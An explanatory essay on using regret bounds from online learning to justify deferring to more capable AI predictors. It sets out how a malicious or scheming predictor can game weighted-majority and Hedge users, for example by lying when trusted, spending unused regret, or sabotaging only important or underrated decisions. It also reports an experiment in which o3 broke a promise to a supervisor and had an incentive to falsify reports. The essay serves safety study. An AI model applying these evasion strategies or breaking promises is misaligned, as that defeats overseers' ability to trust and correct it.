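# Worst-Case Guarantees for Deferring to More Capable Predictors

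## What it means to defer to a better predictor

Deferring to a predictor means acting on its prediction or choice without checking it independently. The predictor may be a person, a statistical model or an AI system. The mathematical literature calls any such source of forecasts or recommendations an expert, regardless of its accuracy. People often defer to doctors, pilots and weather services, usually with some idea of how these advisers trained and what they want. Users of an AI system may know little about it beyond its good record. They may be unable to follow its reasoning or tell whether it shares their aims.

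Online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, offers a way to reason about such advisers. Its central theorems are worst-case guarantees, which limit how badly a learner can do on any sequence of events in the setting, even one an adversary chooses. The learner doesn't need a model of the world or a theory of its advisers' motives. This makes the theorems attractive to anyone who has to rely on a more capable system, and AI safety researchers have tried to use them as a basis for trusting AI systems.

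### AI forecasting in 2026

The urgency of the problem depends on whether AI systems predict better than the people who would consult them. Forecasting contests give the most direct evidence, because the answer to each question becomes known by a set date. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several AI systems level with superforecasters, the small group of people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified as unusually accurate. A test of the hypothesis that system and superforecasters are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading entry, from the company Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too large to reject equal accuracy, but they don't establish it. Cassi AI's system was also the first model to rank above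 the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often call for judgment about one-off events.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasting scores on a scale where an infallible oracle would score 100 and someone who answered "50 per cent" to everything would score 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI forecasters 68.8, an ordinary person 62.8, and a general-purpose language model with no special tuning a little over 61. Even the best forecasters, human or AI, are therefore far from omniscient. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9 per cent to each of a list of events that all then happened.

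The comparison with people is less certain than the decimal places make it appear. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had noted earlier in 2026 that those superforecasters and the latest models had answered none of the same questions. The ranking therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in the fall of 2026.

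*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, argues that the human baseline is a fixed set of forecasts by individuals who worked largely alone and seldom updated, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer. The reply also raises the concern that models may copy market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. An adviser that repeats the market price adds little for a user who could have looked it up.

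Contests with live human opponents answer much of this objection. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus had ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The bot team trailed by 1.25 points per question, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025 it had trailed by 20.03 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports the newest result, in which the professionals led by 0.26 points, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, finishing 12.08 points behind the professionals, so a user who pooled every available adviser would have lost most of the benefit.

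The evidence suggests that AI systems roughly match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Most people who might consult such a system are not superforecasters, so the relevant comparison for them is the ordinary score of 62.8. However, decision-makers usually want conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to crime if the city cuts its police budget. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the experts he consulted still placed them below top superforecasters on these questions. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because we can only observe what happens under the option that was chosen.

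### Work that people cannot check

Forecasting questions get answers, but Ryan Greenblatt expects people to come under pressure to defer where answers are scarce. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that as AI systems grow more capable, it becomes uncompetitive, and then infeasible, to avoid deferring to them on more and more decisions. One reason is that systems only as able as top human experts might run more than thirty times faster, so people who insisted on checking every step would become the bottleneck. Another is that making the next generation of AI systems safe, or choosing a strategy under deep uncertainty, involves confusing conceptual questions on which feedback is poor or absent.

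Deference can be partial or full. A developer could trust an AI system with some tasks, leave others to people, and keep safeguards that would limit the damage from some kinds of misbehavior. In full deference, AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions, and no safeguard would stop them if they were seeking power for their own ends. Greenblatt thinks that fully deferring in a rush poses huge risks but is still likely to be the best strategy available to developers who have little time and cannot get more.

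The argument mostly sets aside the danger of scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims and behaves well under test so that it can pursue them later. Greenblatt assumes that developers deal separately with scheming and anything else that would make behavioral tests badly misleading. This is a large assumption, because Greenblatt estimates that most of the risk that remains for a careful developer with months to spare probably comes from scheming. Worst-case guarantees are interesting because they do not need this assumption. A bound that holds for every sequence of predictions and outcomes also covers a schemer's predictions, as long as the mathematical game resembles the real situation.

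### The repeated game

The game has a user, who is the learner, a set of predictors, and an environment. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) gives a compact version. With the predictions written out, each day runs as follows:

1. Every predictor announces a forecast or recommendation.
2. The user chooses a predictor to follow, possibly at random, and acts.
3. The user learns the outcome.
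4. The user counts the loss of each predictor, including the one followed, and adjusts the rule for choosing tomorrow.

The loss is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that says how bad a prediction or decision turned out to be. For yes-or-no advice it can be 0 when the advice was right and 1 when it was wrong. For probabilities a common choice is the squared error: a forecast of 0.8 loses 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. (Calibration, the property that events given probability *p* happen on a fraction *p* of occasions, is a separate standard.)

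No method can keep its total loss small on every sequence. If a fair coin settles each outcome, every way of guessing is wrong half the time on average. Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin draw the usual conclusion in their lecture notes, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023): without assumptions about the source of the data one cannot say anything meaningful about total loss by itself, and has to measure the learner against something. That something is the comparison class, a set of predictors or strategies fixed in advance. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed member of the class. Over *T* days,

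R(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(iₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i),

where iₜ is the predictor that the user follows on day *t* and ℓₜ(i) is the loss of predictor *i* on that day.

Suppose three advisers are wrong on 20, 35 and 50 of 100 days, and a user who switches between them is wrong on 26. The user's regret is the number of extra mistakes compared with the best adviser, which is 26 − 20 = 6, or 0.06 a day. Over a harder 100 days, the best adviser might be wrong on 48 days and the user on 50. Regret falls to 2, even though the user is wrong almost twice as often as before. The theorems typically bound how fast regret grows. If it grows more slowly than *T*, the number of days, the daily average shrinks toward zero, and in the long run the user does about as well as if they had followed the best adviser from the start.

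The class can be much larger than three advisers. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, an Arbital essay on what one might safely assume about a powerful predictor, Paul Christiano suggests comparing the predictor with every strategy that a living human could carry out. A predictor that matches the best of those strategies is at least human-level. A larger class sets a stronger standard, but it also increases regret. When the user can score every predictor after the fact, including those not followed, regret need only grow with the logarithm of the number of predictors, so going from 10 to 1,000 triples it. When the user can score only the predictor followed, they must try each one separately, and regret typically grows in proportion to the number of predictors, so the same increase multiplies it by 100.

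Feedback thus matters as much as the size of the class. In his foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi distinguishes several kinds. The learner receives the correct answer under full feedback, but only the result of its own choice under bandit feedback. Feedback can also be selective, as when users of a spam filter complain only about mail that reaches the inbox. A lender likewise never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

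An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of losses before the first day. An adaptive adversary chooses each day's losses after seeing what the user has done so far. Neither knows the user's random choice for the current day when setting that day's losses, which is why many methods choose at random. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) considers an intermediate case, in which the adversary reacts only by adding 1 to the user's loss each time the user changes action. An AI system that watches how people respond to its advice and times its errors accordingly is an adaptive adversary.

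*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that regret loses much of its ordinary meaning against an opponent who reacts. In a version of the paper's example, a user chooses between advisers A and B by tossing a fair coin on the first day. Following A that day makes every later loss 1, whomever the user follows afterward, while following B makes every later loss 0. The expected loss over 1,000 days is about 500. Yet regret is zero, because on any given day, with the past as it was, both advisers would have led to the same loss. Someone who had followed B from the start would have lost nothing. The paper calls the difference from this baseline "policy regret" and proves that for every method, some adaptive adversary makes it grow in proportion to time. The first day's choice can lead into a trap, a state from which lost value cannot be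 recovered. A guarantee becomes possible again if the adversary reacts only to the last few actions, because the user can stick with each choice for a block of days long enough for the effects of earlier choices to wear off.

### Why assume nothing about the environment

Much of machine learning theory assumes that the cases a model meets in use are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution as its training cases. Under this assumption, a model that errs on 2 per cent of a large random test sample will err on about 2 per cent of later cases. Christiano calls this the batch guarantee and considers it more or less impossible to apply rigorously in realistic conditions, because data that arrive after training normally differ from the training data.

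A capable adviser is partly responsible for the difference between the cases it was tested on and the cases it later advises on. Suppose a bank tests an AI system on 10,000 past loan applications and then follows its advice. Applicants learn what the system approves and change their forms, managers drop the lines of business it rates poorly, and within a year the applications come from a population that nobody sampled. This can happen without bad intent, but a system with aims of its own could also do it on purpose, by steering its users toward questions they cannot check. Christiano adds that an action may also change the user's judgment, and therefore the score the action receives. Harford makes the related point that forecasts are often attempts to shape the future they describe.

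Greenblatt's strategy has this problem. It relies on tests of behavior, and Greenblatt expects a massive shift between those tests and the work that AI systems would do after people defer to them, so developers would have to show that good behavior in the tests carries over to that work. An online guarantee applies to whatever sequence of cases arises, no matter who influenced it, although it then bounds only regret, with the limits that Arora and colleagues found. It is also mathematically stronger than a batch guarantee, since a standard conversion turns a method with low regret on every sequence into one with a batch guarantee. But online guarantees are crude, and Christiano, who prefers them, grants that they do not describe an algorithm's performance very well, even when its designers had such a guarantee in mind.

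A regret bound can justify deferring to an AI system only if three conditions hold. The user must observe outcomes to score the predictions. Losses must be bounded and recoverable, so that later decisions can make up for the loss from any single one. And the comparison class must contain at least one good adviser, because a user who only matches the best of several bad advisers still does badly.

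## Following whichever predictor has the best record

A user who always follows the predictor with the fewest mistakes so far can do much worse than every predictor available. Suppose there are ten predictors and at least one is good, but the user does not know which. Each day, an adversary can make the current leader wrong and the other nine right. After 1,000 days, the user has made 1,000 mistakes, while each predictor has made about 100. The remedy is to spread trust over all the predictors and shift it gradually as their records diverge.

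### From weighted voting to Hedge

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) builds on the Halving Algorithm, an older method for yes-or-no questions. The older method follows the predictors' majority vote and removes every predictor that errs. If one of ten predictors is perfect, the user makes at most three mistakes, because each mistake removes at least half of the remaining predictors. If none is perfect, the user eventually has no predictors left.

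Littlestone and Warmuth's method reduces the weight of predictors that err instead of removing them. Each predictor starts with a weight of 1, and the user chooses the answer with more total weight. Whenever that answer is wrong, the user multiplies the weight of each predictor that gave it by a fixed factor, say ½. Those predictors held at least half of the total weight, so the total falls to at most ¾ of what it was. With ten predictors, the total is therefore at most 10 × (¾)ᴹ after the user has made *M* mistakes. A predictor that has made *m* mistakes still has a weight of at least (½)ᵐ, which cannot exceed the total. So (½)ᵐ ≤ 10 × (¾)ᴹ, which means that *M* is at most about 2.4*m* + 8. If the best predictor errs 20 times, the user errs at most 56 times, whatever the sequence of questions and answers.

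A gentler penalty brings the multiplier down toward 2, but no deterministic rule can get below that. If one predictor always answers yes and another always answers no, an adversary who can work out the user's answer in advance can make it wrong every time. One of the two predictors is still right at least half the time, so the user makes at least twice as many mistakes as the better predictor. The user can avoid this limit by choosing at random, and Littlestone and Warmuth also analysed a randomised version of their method.

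Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extended the idea to any loss between 0 and 1 and named the result Hedge. Their illustration is a gambler who divides a fixed stake among friends according to how well each has been betting. The same method also goes by the names exponential weights and multiplicative weights, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes. With *N* predictors and a learning rate η, which sets how harshly the user punishes errors, it runs as follows:

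1. Give every predictor a weight of 1.
2. In each round, follow one predictor at random, choosing each with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. Observe the outcome and work out every predictor's loss, including the losses of those not followed.
4. Multiply each predictor's weight by e^(−η × its loss), and repeat from step 2.

In symbols, the update is

wₜ₊₁(i) = wₜ(i) · e^(−ηℓₜ(i)).

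Suppose three predictors each start with a weight of 1, and the rate is set so that each full unit of loss halves a predictor's weight. If only the first is wrong in round one, the weights become ½, 1 and 1, and the user follows them with probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 per cent in round two. Because the weights depend only on total loss, a predictor can recover from a bad start if the others later do worse.

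### Why the bound holds

The proof again compares the total weight with the weight of the best predictor. Wₜ is the total weight at the start of round *t*, *hₜ* is the user's expected loss in that round, *H* is the sum of *hₜ* over *T* rounds, and *L\** is the total loss of the best predictor.

The best predictor's final weight is e^(−ηL\*), so the final total is at least that large. For the other direction, the ratio Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ is the average of e^(−ηℓₜ(i)) over the predictors, each counted by its share of the weight. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, puts this average at no more than e^(−ηhₜ + η²/8) when losses lie between 0 and 1. The total starts at *N*, and multiplying the ratios over all rounds gives

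e^(−ηL\*) ≤ W_(T+1) ≤ N · e^(−ηH + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

H − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the price of learning slowly and the second the price of overreacting to single outcomes. They are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

**regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).**

For 10 predictors and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107 units of excess loss, or 0.011 per round. The learning rate is about 0.043, so one mistake reduces a predictor's weight by roughly 4 per cent. With 1,000 predictors, the bound rises only to about 186. A simpler argument in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound twice as large.

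The bound cannot be much better than this. Suppose a fair coin decides each outcome and ten predictors guess at random. Any user will average 5,000 mistakes over 10,000 rounds, but the luckiest of the ten predictors will typically make about 77 fewer. The user's regret is about 77, even though there was nothing to learn. Freund and Schapire point out that, in general, no method can improve the square-root term by more than a constant factor. Better bounds are possible in easier cases. For example, if the user knows in advance that the best predictor will lose at most 100 units over the 10,000 rounds, a different rate limits regret to about 24.

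The user doesn't need to know *T* if the rate shrinks over time. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi analysed such a rate in their 2006 textbook, and Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proved a tighter bound with the rate √(4 ln N / t) in round *t*. Regret is then at most √(T ln N) however long the game lasts, which is about 152 units in the example. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025), in *From Many Models, One*, use this bound in work on combining macroeconomic forecasts. Chernov's result concerns a user who announces the weighted average of the forecasts, which avoids the randomness of picking one predictor. This works for losses such as squared error, where the loss of the average forecast is never more than the average loss of the forecasts.

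None of these steps requires the predictors to be independent, sincere or consistent. Freund and Schapire let the adversary see the user's current weights before setting the losses, and *Robust Online Learning* (2026) relies on the predictors being free to adapt to what has happened. The bound still does not protect the user from advice that steers them into a worse situation.

### Nine dishonest predictors out of ten

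The bound of 107 extra mistakes still applies if nine of the ten predictors are dishonest, coordinate with one another and know the user's weights. If the honest predictor is wrong in 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds, the user expects at most 1,107 mistakes. Simply lying in every round causes fewer extra mistakes than the bound allows. If the nine do this and the honest predictor is always right, it holds half of the total weight after about 51 rounds, and the user expects about 54 mistakes in the whole game.

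This protection comes from the track record. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) studies a user who must combine experts' reports once, without knowing their past performance. When at most *k* of the experts are dishonest, the best rule for absolute error is to discard the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and average the rest, provided that the dishonest share is below a limit that depends on how informative the honest experts are. If nine of ten experts were dishonest, discarding nine reports from each end would leave none to average.

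The guarantee limits the user's errors only relative to the honest predictor's. If that predictor errs in 4,500 rounds, the user may err in 4,607. The weights measure only accuracy, so the user can't tell from them which predictor is honest. A dishonest predictor that is right more often than the honest one ends up with more weight, and the user benefits from following it for as long as it stays right. The bound also limits only the total excess loss, so dishonest predictors may be able to concentrate their 107 units on the most important decisions. A user who could ask a human for the answer whenever the predictors disagreed would avoid some of these losses, but this would take up the human's time.

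### A malicious expert who knows the outcomes

A small literature covers how much harm a malicious expert can do to a user of this method. In *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) consider two experts who answer yes-or-no questions. The honest expert is right with probability μ in each round, independently of the past. The malicious expert knows μ and the true outcome, and chooses when to lie so that the user's total loss is as large as possible. The user announces the weighted average of the two answers and incurs a loss equal to the distance between that average and the true outcome. Each time an expert is wrong, the user multiplies that expert's weight by a fixed factor ε.

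If the malicious expert must fix its whole sequence of answers in advance, lying every time is close to optimal, and the advantage of cleverer plans vanishes as the game gets longer. For games of limited length, Etesami and colleagues construct a slightly more damaging plan. When the honest expert is right 80 per cent of the time, the malicious one repeats a pattern of one lie and four truths for half the game and then lies until the end. They conclude that the algorithm is not very robust, since even a naive liar does nearly as much harm as the best planner. This is a harsh reading of the result, because the liar soon loses its influence and the average loss under either plan tends to 1 − μ, the honest expert's own error rate.

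A malicious expert that adapts during the game can do lasting damage. Etesami and colleagues show how to compute its best strategy in time proportional to the cube of the number of rounds. This is feasible because the relative weight of the malicious and honest experts depends only on how many more mistakes one has made than the other, so many histories lead to the same position. In their simulations, the adaptive expert's advantage over malicious experts with fixed plans grew as the game got longer. In simulations with one adaptive malicious expert and four honest ones, when the four were equally accurate, the losses closely matched those in a game with a single honest expert who held their combined weight.

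Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) proved in *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* that an adaptive liar can push the user's long-run average loss above 1 − μ, though never above 1 − μ². Their proof uses a strategy that alternates between two levels of trust. Suppose μ = 0.8, the user halves weights after mistakes, and the experts start with equal weight.

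- While the malicious expert holds half of the weight, it lies. If the honest expert is right, the user loses ½ and the liar's share falls to a third. If the honest expert is also wrong, the user loses 1 and the shares stay the same.
- While its share is a third, it tells the truth. If the honest expert is right, the user loses nothing. If the honest expert is wrong, the user loses ⅔ and the malicious expert's share returns to a half.

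In the long run the malicious expert lies a fifth of the time, so each expert is wrong in about 20 per cent of rounds. But the user loses 0.227 units a round, or about 2,267 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 2,000 for either expert. The user loses more because they always trust the malicious expert more when it is about to lie than when it is about to tell the truth.

This result is consistent with the square-root bound, which requires a learning rate suited to the length of the game. Halving weights corresponds to a rate of 0.69, but the right rate for two experts and 10,000 rounds is about 0.024. For a fixed penalty, Freund and Schapire proved only that the user's loss is at most a constant multiple of the best expert's loss plus a constant. With halving, the multiple is 1.39, so the user could lose up to about 2,774 units, and 2,267 is well within that limit. This limit is tighter than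 1 − μ², which would allow 3,600. At the slower rate, regret cannot exceed 59 units, and the same two-level strategy gains the malicious expert only about 9.

For a game of unknown length, Bayraktar and colleagues propose a rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t and argue that the average loss then falls to 1 − μ. They use a regret bound, which limits the user's total loss to the honest expert's loss plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average per round falls to zero. No method can guarantee a lower average loss, because a malicious expert that always lies forces a loss of at least 1 − μ. They therefore call the adaptive algorithm asymptotically optimal.

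The paper's claim of optimality holds if the user recalculates every weight in each round from the expert's whole record at the current rate, as in Chernov's version and the theorem the paper cites. But the update written in the paper multiplies the previous weight by a penalty that gets milder over time, so an early mistake permanently counts for more than a late one. The theorem does not cover this update, and a malicious expert can exploit it by telling the truth for a long time before lying. Suppose μ = 0.8 and the malicious expert tells the truth for 6,400 rounds, then lies for 3,600. Under the paper's update, the late penalties are so mild that this expert keeps most of the weight until near the end, and the user loses roughly 3,500 units. If the user instead recalculates the weights from the whole record, the malicious expert loses its lead after about 1,600 lies, and the user's total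 loss is close to the honest expert's 2,000.

### A novice facing experts who disagree

Philosophers have approached the same problem from the advice-seeker's perspective. In 2001 Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could justifiably trust one of two rival experts when judging between them seems to require knowledge the novice lacks. Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence but offered no algorithm for using them. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert advice*, proposes weighted averaging as that algorithm. The novice can combine both experts' judgments into one that will be nearly as accurate over time as the better expert's, without having to choose between them.

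The proposal works only for what Goldman calls exoteric statements, whose truth the novice can find out. A novice who watches two mathematicians give different answers to a hard problem learns nothing about which to trust, unless a reliable computer can check the answers. Herrmann accepts this limit and adds that the questions must form a sequence. For policy makers, Herrmann recommends questions about narrow, repeated quantities such as quarterly inflation or the frequency of storms. A practical obstacle is that people may dispute whether an outcome occurred, since losing experts have an incentive to reinterpret their forecasts. To address this, Herrmann borrows a test from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, under which a question is clear enough if a clairvoyant could settle it without asking what it meant.

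Another difficulty is that policies can change the events that experts predict. How a city splits its disaster budget between hurricanes and heatwaves doesn't change the chance of a hurricane, so ordinary forecasts are enough. But a housing policy changes house prices, so the policy maker needs conditional forecasts. Herrmann suggests asking the experts for a separate forecast for each option and treating the outcome of the option not chosen as unobserved, but leaves open whether the guarantees would still hold.

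Herrmann considers Bayesian updating on the experts' testimony ideal but infeasible, because no policy maker could write down probabilities for everything the experts might say and everything their testimony might bear on. Weighted averaging needs only a list of forecasts and outcomes. Herrmann also thinks rival political groups could accept it, since all experts start with equal weight, anyone can check the arithmetic, and each group expects its own experts to do well.

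The policy maker could still cheat through the choice of questions. Someone who wants to follow weak environmental experts could merge environmental, military and cyber questions into a "security" category where those experts score well overall. Herrmann proposes keeping separate weights for separate subjects, and he expects such a merger to be too obvious to defend in public.

Herrmann's replies about malicious experts are less convincing when the expert is far more capable than its rivals. One reply is that the attacks in the literature require an expert who knows the outcomes in advance, which no real adviser does. Etesami and colleagues give this some support by proving that a malicious expert with no information about the outcomes can do no better than toss a coin. But a predictor much more accurate than its rivals falls between these two cases, and gets closer to knowing the outcomes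 in advance as it improves.

Herrmann also considers an expert who slants its forecasts to bring about a policy it favours. Such an expert must first earn a high weight by predicting well, and then loses weight each time it misleads. Herrmann infers that manipulation will be rare because it reduces the expert's influence. With ten predictors and 10,000 rounds, however, a predictor that holds 90 per cent of the weight, and lies once while the others are right, still holds 89.6 per cent afterward. It could do this about 51 times before its share fell to half, and the weight it loses does not depend on how important the decision is.

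## A predictor that is accurate on average and wrong when it matters

A regret bound adds up losses without regard to which questions they came from, so a predictor can offset a few disastrous answers with many small successes on unimportant questions. Christiano describes how this could happen in his Arbital essay on online guarantees. Suppose users know only that a predictor does as well in total as any strategy a human could carry out. Suppose also that its questions include some trivial detail that looks random to people but that the predictor can forecast well. For each correct forecast of that detail, the predictor can give one completely wrong answer when users rely on it for an important decision. If it makes at least as many of these correct forecasts as there are important decisions, it can get every important decision wrong and still match the human.

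Consider a human and a model that both answer 10,000 questions, 100 of them important:

| | Human's loss | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 routine questions | 0.20 each, 1,980 in total | 0.15 each, 1,485 in total |
| 100 important questions | 0.20 each, 20 in total | 1 each, 100 in total |
| All questions | 2,000 | 1,585 |

The model beats the human by 415 units in total, even though it fails every important question. Compared with the human, it gains 0.05 units on each routine question and loses 0.80 on each important one, so the gains from 16 routine questions offset one failure. It could fail as many as 588 questions this way and still be ahead.

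Hedge makes this problem worse. If the important questions come at regular intervals, a user of Hedge follows the human less than 1 per cent of the time by halfway through the sequence. The user's total loss stays close to the model's 1,585, as the theorem guarantees, and includes almost all of the model's failures in the second half.

Christiano considers this a very unnatural way for a predictor to behave. The construction shows only that a guarantee about total loss doesn't rule it out.

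### Comparing the predictor with modified versions of itself

Following the model on routine questions and the human on important ones would lose 1,485 + 20 = 1,505 units, 80 fewer than always following the model. Christiano proposes adding strategies like this to the comparison class, so that it contains every simple modification of the predictor. The class might include every strategy a human could carry out while consulting the predictor, or every linear formula that uses the predictor's output as an additional input. A predictor with low regret against such a class has no large weakness that a simple change would fix. Swap regret, which compares a learner with rules that replace every use of one action by another, is a special case of this kind of regret.

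The more regret the guarantee permits, the less it protects the user. For a class of two strategies and 10,000 rounds, the standard bound is 59 units. The model in the example has a regret of 80 units, so it would violate this bound, but a model that failed 73 of the 100 important questions would not. For 1,000 modifications, the bound is 186 units, and a model could fail all 100 important questions without violating it.

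The class must also contain the right modification. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and a linear formula uses the model's answer and a flag that marks important questions. The formula gives the model's answer the same weight on every question, so it can't trust the model on routine questions and ignore it on important ones. To do that, it would need another input that combines the answer with the flag. If the model always got important questions wrong, a formula with that input could even reverse those answers and get them all right. A careful saboteur would therefore answer important questions at random. It would lose about 0.5 on each, and the team's advantage would shrink from 80 units to 30, which is within even the smaller bound.

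This repair also assumes that the human's judgment is a good fallback. If people do no better than chance on the important questions, giving them those questions is no better than using a model that guesses. Christiano calls the approach unsatisfying, "to say the least."

### Weighting losses by stakes

A more direct fix is to multiply each loss by the stakes, the most value the decision can gain or destroy. If an important question matters 100 times as much as a routine one, the human's weighted loss is 1,980 + 2,000 = 3,980 and the model's is 1,485 + 10,000 = 11,485. By this measure the human is clearly the better predictor, so Hedge will move toward the human.

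The proof of Hedge's bound still works, with one change. In a round with stakes *s*, losses can range from 0 to *s* instead of from 0 to 1, so the error term η²/8 becomes η²s²/8. With the best learning rate, the bound is

regret ≤ √(½ ln N · Σₜ sₜ²).

If all stakes are 1, this is the original bound. In the example, it is about 592 weighted units, roughly the value of six important decisions. Only 1 per cent of the questions are important, but these account for almost all of the sum because the stakes are squared.

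The user has to assign roughly correct stakes to each decision before seeing its outcome, which is difficult when the adviser understands the situation better than the user. A request to approve a software change might look routine to the user, while the model correctly predicts that the change will disable a backup. A saboteur would give bad advice on the decisions whose stakes the user had most underestimated, and those failures would add little to the weighted total.

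### A separate guarantee for important rounds

The user could instead run a second copy of Hedge on the important questions only. This copy starts with equal weights and ignores all routine answers, so the model can't carry over credit from trivia. With two predictors and *n* important rounds, the user's excess loss over the better predictor on those rounds is at most √((n/2) ln 2):

| Important rounds | Excess loss in total | Excess loss per round |
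|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | at most 58.9 | at most 0.006 |
| 100 | at most 5.9 | at most 0.059 |
| 10 | at most 1.9 | at most 0.19 |
| 1 | at most 0.59 | at most 0.59 |

With 100 important rounds, the user loses at most 25.9 units on them, compared with 20 for the human and 100 for the model. The user would do slightly better than this bound against the model in the example, because the second copy would follow the model in only about four important rounds before nearly all the weight moved to the human.

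This repair doesn't require precise stakes, but the user still has to mark the important questions in advance and learn how each one turned out. A user who doesn't know which kinds of question will matter can keep separate weights for medical questions, financial questions and so on. But more categories mean a shorter record in each, and the last column shows how quickly this weakens the guarantee. A model can also sabotage selectively within a category. If only five of the 100 important decisions are irreversible, it can be honest on the other 95 and fail those five, and its excess loss will still be within the bound of 5.9.

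### A single decisive round

When only one decision matters, none of these repairs helps. The separate guarantee permits an expected excess loss of 0.59, worse than the 0.5 the user could ensure by tossing a coin between the two predictors. Weighting by stakes gives the same result. If one decision has stakes of 10,000 and the other 9,999 have stakes of 1 each, the bound is about 5,887 units, or 59 per cent of the stakes of the decisive one. Adding a modification that follows the human on the decisive question doesn't help either, because the model's failure there adds only 0.80 to its regret, far less than any of the bounds for 10,000 rounds permits.

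A cleverer algorithm couldn't do much better. Suppose two predictors give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and an adversary knows how likely the user is to follow each. The adversary makes the less favoured one right, so the user is wrong with probability at least one half. A long record from earlier questions doesn't change this, because the adversary can arrange any record before the decisive round. If ten predictors recommend ten different actions and only one is good, the adversary can raise the user's probability of error to 90 per cent. Hedge protects the user by learning from mistakes, but here no decisions remain after the mistake.

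### Regret that has not been used up

Even with a strong comparison class, a predictor can fail selectively, because it may have accumulated much less regret than its bound allows. Christiano discussed this with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. Dai first suggested having the predictor reach its regret bound during training. If the bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, *T*, a predictor that has already reached it can add only about 1/√T units of regret per round afterward, however much the questions change. For a choice among ten predictors, the bound after a million rounds is about 1,073 units and grows by only about 0.0005 units per round.

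Christiano replied that this is extremely infeasible because developers would have to know the exact bound and find every possible mistake the model could make. Dai then pointed out that if they can't, a model whose regret is 1,000 units below the bound could get the next 1,000 questions wrong and still satisfy the guarantee. In the example with ten predictors, such a model would have a regret of 73 after a million questions, which looks like an excellent record.

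Christiano accepted the point but relied on the bound only for tasks where average performance is what matters. A developer who needs one good answer could ask 1,001 times, which might still be a tiny fraction of all training. Similarly, an AI system could repeatedly test whether another model is robust. If the tester fails 10 per cent of the time, developers lose a tenth of their tests, but the rest can still expose a flaw.

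This defence doesn't extend to decisions that developers can't repeat. Dai warned that the errors still allowed by the regret bound might occur after deployment, when human feedback could be far too slow for fast AI systems. Christiano agreed, adding that the same is true of any machine learning system and that developers generally won't be able to use corrective data after a catastrophic failure. He was still relatively optimistic that a system could learn enough from people to behave well on unfamiliar questions, especially if developers could break hard questions into very simple ones.

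### Evidence from current models

A model could err selectively without planning to. Christiano's essay describes a predictor that developers train on questions they can answer, hoping it will also answer questions they can't. The predictor might learn to give the correct answer or the answer people would give. These answers match throughout the training data and differ only where people are mistaken or ignorant. If developers can't produce examples where the two answers differ, Christiano notes, they can't test which one the predictor has learned to give.

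In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test a related possibility, that a model is honest only when it believes honesty will score well. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from one run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained them further on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. This contrast matters because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that its developers want the same thing.

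Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish the task. A snapshot from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The rates for an early snapshot were 40 and 24 per cent. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

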